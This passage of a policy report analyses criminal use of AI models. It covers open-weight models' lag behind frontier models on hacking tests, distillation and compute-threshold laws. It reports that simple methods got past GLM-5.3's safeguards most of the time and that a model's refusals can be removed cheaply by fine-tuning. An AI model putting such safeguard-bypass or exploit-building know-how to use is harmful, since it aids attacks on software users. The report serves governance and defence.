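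If only hosted services share information, the record could become more lopsided. If sharing raised detection of hosted operations from 30% to 50% in the earlier example, the record would show 500 hosted cases and 20 local ones, or 96% hosted. Investigators would know more about hosted misuse, but anyone who took the record at face value would overestimate the hosted share even more.

### The data that would test the claim

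The most useful figures would be bans per unit of use for each model, broken down by type of misuse. A company that wanted to keep its sales figures secret could publish only the ratios between models. Companies should also compare offenders with honest customers doing similar work, since hackers and ordinary programmers may both use whatever model their coding agent offers by default.

A company could find out whether criminals use one model more than another, or are just caught more often on it, by checking a random sample of each model's conversations, including those its filters hadn't flagged. If one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of a million per model would contain about 100 malicious ones, enough to detect a twofold difference between models. Software would have to read most of the conversations, and customers might reasonably object even to that.

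Seized devices and court records could reveal criminals' use of local models, which AI companies can't see. Police would need to examine every device seized in a given type of case, including those with no sign of AI use, and record any model files, chat histories and access keys. A mention of "ChatGPT" or "AI" in a court record would be of little use without the version and date. People who get caught may be less skilled than those who don't, which would bias this sample too.

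Researchers could also compare two independent lists of cases to estimate how many are missing from both, a method epidemiologists call capture-recapture. Suppose police know of 100 operations that use local models, a security firm knows of 50, and five appear on both lists. The police list includes a tenth of the firm's cases, so it probably includes about a tenth of all cases, which implies a total of about 1,000. If the police and the firm exchange tips, the overlap will be too large, which will make the estimate too low.

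| Data | Result that would support the claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bans per unit of use, adjusted for detection | Offenders use small models for easy tasks and stronger ones where failures are costly | Offenders use frontier models even for easy tasks when they pay for each request |
| Models on seized devices and in court records | Most offenders used the cheapest model that could do the task | Many paid more for ability they didn't need, or persisted with weak models that failed |
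| What banned users do next | They move to the next cheapest model that is good enough | They return to a familiar product at a higher total cost, or accept a worse model to avoid refusals |

To track what banned users do next, companies would have to recognise the same person on different platforms. They could compare coded versions of payment details or phone numbers without exchanging the originals, although careful offenders would change both. A company could get a clearer test of whether a new safeguard drives users to competitors by introducing it in some randomly chosen regions before others. If misuse of its model fell in those regions and misuse of other companies' models rose there, the safeguard probably caused some users to switch. If misuse fell without rising elsewhere, the result would be harder to interpret, because the users might have given up or might be running a model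 on their own computers.

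## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach cheap and open models?

The cheapest adequate model for a task changes because cheap models improve while many tasks stay the same. Claude Opus 4.5, which the attacker in the OALABS case used, was at or very close to the frontier in February 2026. By June, anyone could download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that gets about as far as Opus 4.5 in simulated break-ins. Capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in a frontier model and appearing in an open-weight or cheaper one. For hacking, the main estimates from 2026 put the lag of the best open-weight models at four to seven months. Estimates for general ability vary more, from about two to ten months.

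### AISI's measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two open-weight models with older closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks suit technical people with little security experience, and the hardest eight suit experts with at least ten years' experience in security.

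AISI measured the lag by finding a closed model with a success rate similar to the open model's and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on June 16, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released just over four months earlier, on February 5. The two models were also similar at each of the four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

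The lag was longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out.

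We expect the gap to be wider for long attacks because small differences in reliability add up over many steps, as in the earlier fifty-step example. A criminal who wants a model to run a whole break-in may therefore have to wait longer for an open-weight replacement than one who wants it to write a single script.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports the finding that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 perform similarly on shorter tasks. It used different tests and also found the two models' hacking abilities similar.

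### Why other estimates differ

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Barry works with Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many hacking tests into one index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a lag of only 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched an earlier score by Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights were released on November 4.

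Much of the difference comes from what the tests cover. Raschka used an index of general ability, and an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on that index at release. But NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found that Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks that required turning a known browser flaw into an attack that could run any code. The most capable models succeeded at 20 of them on average.

The lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 because Raschka counted back from December 3 instead of from its release, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The lag at release is more useful to defenders, who want to know how long a capability stays out of attackers' reach. GLM-5.3 had been available for about seven weeks when Barry's figures came out, so counting from October instead of August would add about seven weeks to its lag. Raschka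 also considers only closed models that anyone can buy, which leaves out Mythos and can make the lag look shorter.

Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 3.4 months behind on a general index, while CAISI, whose evaluation included its own private test, judged it similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. CAISI found almost no difference between GLM-5.2 (98.6%) and Claude Mythos Preview (99.5%) on competition mathematics problems, because both scored close to the maximum. On CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

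How far open-weight models trail in capability depends on how fast the frontier is moving, as well as on the lag in months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that they lag closed models by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5).

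| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated break-ins | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Several | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
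| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 on December 3 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | Various | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

These estimates all concern the best open-weight models, which are large. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so running it requires a server or a hosting company. Models that fit on a home computer take longer to catch up. They match the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

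### Efficiency, copying and price

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, and better chips make each unit of computation cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023) argue that this has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer can train a better model on the same budget. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as their older ones spread to other developers.

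For example, suppose a leading company trains with four times as much computation as its follower, and the computation needed for any given capability halves every six months. The follower reaches the leader's current level after two halvings, or one year. By then the leader can use the same amount of computation to train a model that would have needed four times as much a year earlier, so it is still a year ahead. If the computation needed halves every three months instead, the lag falls to six months, even though the follower still has a quarter of the leader's computation. Faster efficiency gains can therefore both speed up progress at the frontier and shorten the lag.

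For crimes with a fixed standard, only the access effect matters. A phishing email needs to be fluent, and once a free model can write one, later frontier models don't change which adequate model is cheapest. But an attacker trying to break into a well-defended company may need a better model each year to get the same result, because defenders use new models too. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a similar split among legitimate users, in which costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

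Developers also make small models more capable by training them on more data. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had used about 20 times as much data per parameter as a 2022 study recommended for getting the best model from a given training budget. The extra training is expensive, but the developer pays for it once, and everyone who runs the smaller model saves money.

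Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, spreads capabilities faster still, but it doesn't transfer the original model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used exchanges from a huge distillation campaign against Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation improved models significantly with fewer exchanges than such campaigns collected. It could also help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

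It is hard to tell how much of Qwen's ability came from Claude, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing its competitors' progress to copying. Copied models may also be good at some tasks and weak at others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, which would explain its weakness at hacking. A White House memorandum from April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently was, and gives GLM-5.1's hacking abilities as a counterexample.

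Prices for a fixed level of ability can fall quickly. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so the cost per attempt is also the cost per success, leaving aside the user's labour and risk. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The difference was much smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These figures use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may vary.

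The savings are less impressive on harder work. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the cheaper model didn't get nearly as far. Open-weight models close to the frontier aren't always very cheap. In September, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

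### From Mythos to a free equivalent

Building a working attack from a software flaw without human help is one capability that illustrates these lags. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it considered able to build sophisticated attacks of this kind.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Selected defenders get Mythos Preview | 0 |
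| April 30 | AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is close behind | 23 |
| June 16 | Zhipu releases GLM-5.2, which is still far behind | 70 |
| August 14 | Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | 129 |
| About August 28 | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| November 4 | Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. No earlier model had completed it. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version given to defenders was much better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks. GLM-5.2 was well behind both when CAISI tested this skill, scoring 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

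Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

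By that standard, the lag was 143 days, or just under five months. But Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, a record for an openly available model but still behind the leading models. The lag is 211 days, or about seven months, with a stricter end point, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, the somewhat stronger successor to Mythos Preview, on three new cyber ranges, although these test whole break-ins and not just this one skill.

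Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. That is a surprisingly short lead for such a big advance. If open-weight models had stayed four months behind the trend, they would have needed about 11 months to match Mythos Preview.

A model that anyone can download can still be expensive to use. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser through flaws that Mozilla had fixed in public code but not yet in users' browsers. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. But the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preparation and preliminary tests. They spent about the same on Google Chrome without success.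 A ransomware group could easily afford $1,000, but a petty fraudster would have little reason to spend it.

### How defenders can use the interval

While the lag lasts, defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Some of this increase may reflect extra spending, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work.

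Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers find the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 took as little as 12 hours to build an attack. Many organisations are much slower than browser makers. Recorded Future found that attackers still exploit many flaws from before 2025, and a few months' head start doesn't help those victims.

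Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had started calling "Black October", and cites reports that incident responders were overstretched. Lambert's best guess is that more people and money are going into patching, and that the strain is a sign that the system is working.

### Is it still worth restricting the best model?

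In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Lawfare, June 2026), Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should worry less about controlling frontier models and more about securing their own and companies' systems. Uren thinks ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model and, like Flyingpenguin, that Qwen 3.6 would have been enough for the OALABS attacker. Uren also doubts that stricter safeguards on closed models would help much, because a company often can't tell a criminal from a legitimate security tester without knowing what they intend.

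Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any one difficult task, so an agent that can help privately with many ordinary tasks could change it more than a model that excels at finding new flaws. Epoch AI's review gives this some support, as it concluded that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. The lag before cheap and open models catch up may therefore protect defenders less from criminals finding flaws than from criminals exploiting them.

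These arguments are persuasive about ordinary break-ins, for which an open-weight model is often already good enough, but weaker for new capabilities. Uren accepts that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns, and GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at the time. Even if every capability eventually spreads, a delay is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose those with early access fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. They will have fixed 41% of the flaws if attackers get an equivalent model after five months, but only 19% if attackers get one after two.

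Restrictions can also lengthen the lag, a factor missing from Uren's argument. For example, Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities because of its safeguards. But Zhipu turned to another American company's best model instead, and released GLM-5.3 soon afterwards. A company's restrictions therefore delay copying only for as long as its competitors also restrict their models.

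## What does this mean for rules triggered by training compute?

Most laws on the most powerful AI models identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Extra duties apply above a set number, called the compute threshold. The open-weight models that researchers have named in real malware and propaganda fall below the thresholds in force, some of them far below. This is a serious objection to the laws if they are meant to reduce everyday crime, but a much weaker one if they are meant to prevent rare catastrophes, which is their stated purpose.

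### Estimating training compute

For language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

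For example, the LAMEHUG malware used the coding version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Alibaba trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is about three times as high, and California's 10^26 is 29 times as high. Alibaba trained the coding version on about 5.5 trillion more tokens, which brings the total to 4.5 × 10^24, still below both thresholds.

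| Model | Where it turned up | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | The original WormGPT | 6 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.14% |
| Llama 3 8B | Probably CopyCop's fake newspapers | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | LAMEHUG | 32 billion | 23.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10^24 | 45% |

The table leaves out the hosted models in the published cases, such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because their developers do not publish the figures needed for the estimate. We therefore know only that most of the misused open-weight models are below the thresholds. We can't say the same of misused models overall, because most of the known cases involve hosted models.

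The formula is less reliable for the newest models. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Even if GLM-5.3 used all 320 billion of its parameters on every token, Zhipu would have had to train it on 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. If it uses a tenth of them at a time and Zhipu trained it on 30 trillion tokens, both of which are guesses, the total is about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold too. The formula also leaves out some of the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards its successes. This can add a great deal to the total.

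### The rules in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of these thresholds. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, its number of users or other criteria, so it can apply these requirements to a small but dangerous model.

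Other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, which would include Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder but not GPT-J. The Act also exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that "open-source" is ambiguous here. A strict definition requires developers to publish their training data, which most who release open-weight models do not do, while a loose one could let risky models avoid scrutiny.

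California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

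An earlier version of SB 53 also covered some models below the threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed these models and the independent audits planned from 2030 to address opponents' concerns. The bill's text, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need more legislation.

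New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The state amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act identified large developers by their spending on computation, while the amended one uses annual revenue above $500 million. Universities doing academic research are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

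The amendment also seems to have removed a rule that would have covered some smaller models. According to a summary on JD Supra, the original act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended definition counts only the operations used to train and modify the model itself. A developer can therefore copy some of a covered model's abilities into a smaller one that the act does not cover.

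| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | The Commission can designate models below it | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | In force |
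| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending for the fuller duties | Transparency and incident reports; framework and yearly audit for large developers | Not law; since revised |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026, California's government published recommendations for a stricter regime, which are not yet law. They include independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards that "all AI companies must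 follow". Taken literally, that would include companies whose models are trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### The bills in Congress

The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), operations used in later substantial modifications count toward the total, and the bill sorts developers into tiers by how much they spend on AI development. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would count as "large" and need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these figures may be out of date.

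*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers in two rival bills without giving a compute threshold for either. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier" AI but also gives no number.

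The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, so the government could cap it directly as well as use it to decide which models to regulate.

People also disagree about where to set a federal threshold. In October, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill written by Anthropic that set it at 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks argued that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Yet even a threshold of 10^25 would miss all three models in the first table. To cover LAMEHUG's model, the threshold would have to be below 4.5 × 10^24. To cover CopyCop's, it would have to be below 7.2 × 10^23, which would cover many more startups than the draft Sacks opposed.

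### Why compute may be the wrong test

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform older, larger ones, and developers can greatly improve a model after its initial training. Hooker concluded that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, would probably fail to reduce risk.

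The history of misuse partly supports this argument. A model below the threshold can also be unusually easy to misuse, because training compute doesn't indicate how often a model refuses harmful requests, even if it may roughly indicate what the model can do. When SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below the law's threshold, although CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

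Compute thresholds can also miss modified copies of models. By the formula, removing the refusals from an eight-billion-parameter model by training it on ten million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the computation used to train Llama 3 8B. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. SB 53 counts modifications towards a model's total, but its duties apply to developers who themselves use enough computation to reach the threshold. Neither set of rules covers a hobbyist who publishes such a copy, even though it may be more useful to criminals than the original.

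A fixed threshold also covers fewer and fewer of the models with a given capability, because the computation needed to reach that capability keeps falling. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 FLOP in about four and a half years. If efficiency doubles every six months, the same drop will happen in 20 months. California's Department of Technology has to review the threshold every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change it. Distillation can bring a capability below the threshold even sooner, since the computation that trained the original model does not count towards the copy's total.

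Computation at the time of use further weakens the connection between training compute and what a model can do. Suppose a model finds a software flaw in 20% of attempts. A user who makes ten independent attempts, and can recognise a success, has an 89% chance of finding the flaw (1 − 0.8^10). Letting the model reason for longer can have a similar effect. Neither changes the model's training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which supports thresholds, acknowledges that the trade-off between computation in training and in use may vary between tasks. A regulator therefore cannot correct for this by adding a fixed allowance for computation in use.

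De Gregorio is less hostile to thresholds than Hooker is. He accepts compute as a proxy for capability but warns that a rigid rule could cover inefficient, harmless models and miss efficient, dangerous ones. He would let regulators adjust a model's status after testing, as the EU already can to some extent.

### Why lawmakers use it anyway

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as an initial filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it, and it broadly tracks capability. They agree that it is an imperfect measure of risk and should not determine by itself which safeguards a model needs. They think passing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results of that examination should determine what happens next. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* likewise gives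 ease of use as the main reason for relying on thresholds.

The value of a training-compute threshold as a filter depends on how many dangerous models it misses. Suppose developers release 500 general-purpose models in a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a thorough examination costs $500,000. Examining all 500 would cost $250 million. If 20 models are above the threshold, examining only those would cost $10 million, which is good value if they include nine of the ten dangerous models. But if efficient training and distillation leave only five of the ten above the threshold, the regulator finds half of them for the same $10 million and needs another way to look for the rest.

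This arrangement benefits small developers, because a startup that trains a modest model does not have to prove that the model is harmless. The original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act made this part of their case, and Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says that the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Revenue tests narrow the coverage further. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would have excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

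Supporters can also reply that a law meant to prevent catastrophes has not failed when a spammer uses an exempt model. The bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The state laws use similar definitions (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*).

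The words "single incident" exclude a lot of crime. If fraudsters used small models to take $5,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would total $1 billion, but they would come from 200,000 separate frauds. The Great American AI Act draft left out the single-incident requirement, so it might have treated those losses as one catastrophic risk if the fraud met the rest of the definition. But the draft covered only developers who met a separate test, so the developer of a small model would not necessarily have been included.

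The best argument for thresholds is that new capabilities usually appear first in models trained with a lot of compute. If tests find a dangerous ability in one of these models, governments and defenders get a warning before cheaper models have it, so a threshold could help indirectly against misuse of small models. The earlier estimates suggest about four to seven months' warning for hacking abilities. The developer can also still restrict access to the large model if it has not published the weights.

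This benefit depends on what a law makes developers do after they pass the threshold. A transparency report published on the day of release gives defenders less time than tests during development would. The warning is also less reliable when a developer trains an efficient model for one dangerous skill. GLM-5.3, for example, may have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Defenders already had the warning from American frontier models in that case, but a future specialised model might reach a dangerous ability first.

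### What evidence on misuse can settle

The factual part of the objection can be checked against evidence on misuse. LAMEHUG and CopyCop show that models below the thresholds are good enough for some espionage and propaganda. If AI companies published each model's training compute along with its rate of misuse, outsiders could find out how much misuse happens above the thresholds. Instead of the exact compute, the companies could report only whether each model is above or below each threshold, which would reveal little about how they trained it.

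Such data would also test whether the duties make a difference. Suppose two hosted models have similar abilities, but one is just above the 10^26 threshold and the other just below. If the one above the threshold has stronger safeguards and less misuse per user, the law may be helping. The comparison would be unreliable if one company had more careful customers or detected less of its misuse. It would also be hard to find enough pairs, because few models are near the threshold at any one time.

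Researchers cannot use misuse data to determine how likely a mass-casualty attack is or how well compute predicts capability. For the second question, they need tests of many models with known training compute. An early warning's usefulness depends on how quickly defenders act on it. Whether a law should spare startups if that means missing some dangerous models is partly a question of values.

Someone who believes that frontier models create most of the catastrophic risk could therefore support a threshold of 10^26 operations, even if they fully accept the argument that criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job. Someone who wants the same law to reduce phishing has much less reason to support it. Both sides sometimes argue as if catastrophic risk and the risk of phishing were the same thing.

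### What other rules would catch

**Capability tests** are a more direct measure of what worries lawmakers than training compute is. De Gregorio suggests controlling specific high-risk abilities, such as consistently building working attacks on critical flaws. Such a test could flag GLM-5.3 whatever its training compute. It probably wouldn't flag Qwen2.5-Coder, which only had to write one-line commands for LAMEHUG, because a test strict enough to flag that model would flag most coding models. Regulators also have to decide which of the thousands of models to test, and a compute threshold is one way to choose. A cheap screening test for popular models below the threshold would be a sensible addition.

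**Rules for companies** could cover every model that a large developer sells, including its small ones. The state laws do not go this far, because their revenue tests only add duties for companies that have already passed the compute threshold. If lawmakers dropped the compute requirement, a $500 million revenue test would cover Claude Haiku 4.5 along with Anthropic's stronger models. It would still miss a lab with little revenue and the seller of the leaked criminal service, who took in at most about $140,000. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing laws such as SB 53, lists which companies to cover as one of the design choices California still has to make.

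**Duties on hosts and resellers** would apply closer to where misuse happens. LAMEHUG sent its requests through Hugging Face, so a host required to look for suspicious patterns might have noticed it, although each request was short and fairly ordinary. The amended RAISE Act excludes companies that only host, license, deploy or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

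Lawmakers have considered broader coverage before. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's failed SB 1047 included duties for companies that supply computing power. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress, which ended in January 2025, also had a section on overseeing rented computing infrastructure. Such duties could make lawful brokers check the wrapper services that buy from them. They would not affect a model running on the offender's own computer, and a criminal reseller would ignore them.

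**Identity checks** make it more expensive to replace a banned account. In the earlier example, bans add 40 cents to each attempt when a new account costs $20. If identity checks raise that price to $200, bans add $4 to each attempt. A success at the short task on the weak model then costs about $4.50 instead of $0.50, and a success at the fifty-step task on the strong model costs about $48 instead of $42. If bans are equally common for both tasks, the checks are a much bigger obstacle for petty offenders than for people breaking into companies. They may push petty offenders towards open-weight models. They also do little against someone using a victim's account, because the victim has already passed the check.

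**Laws on harmful uses** apply whichever model the offender used. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, so prosecutors do not have to show that a model was large or that a developer was careless. But police have to identify the offender, who is often abroad, and punishment for a mass-casualty attack would come too late to prevent the harm.

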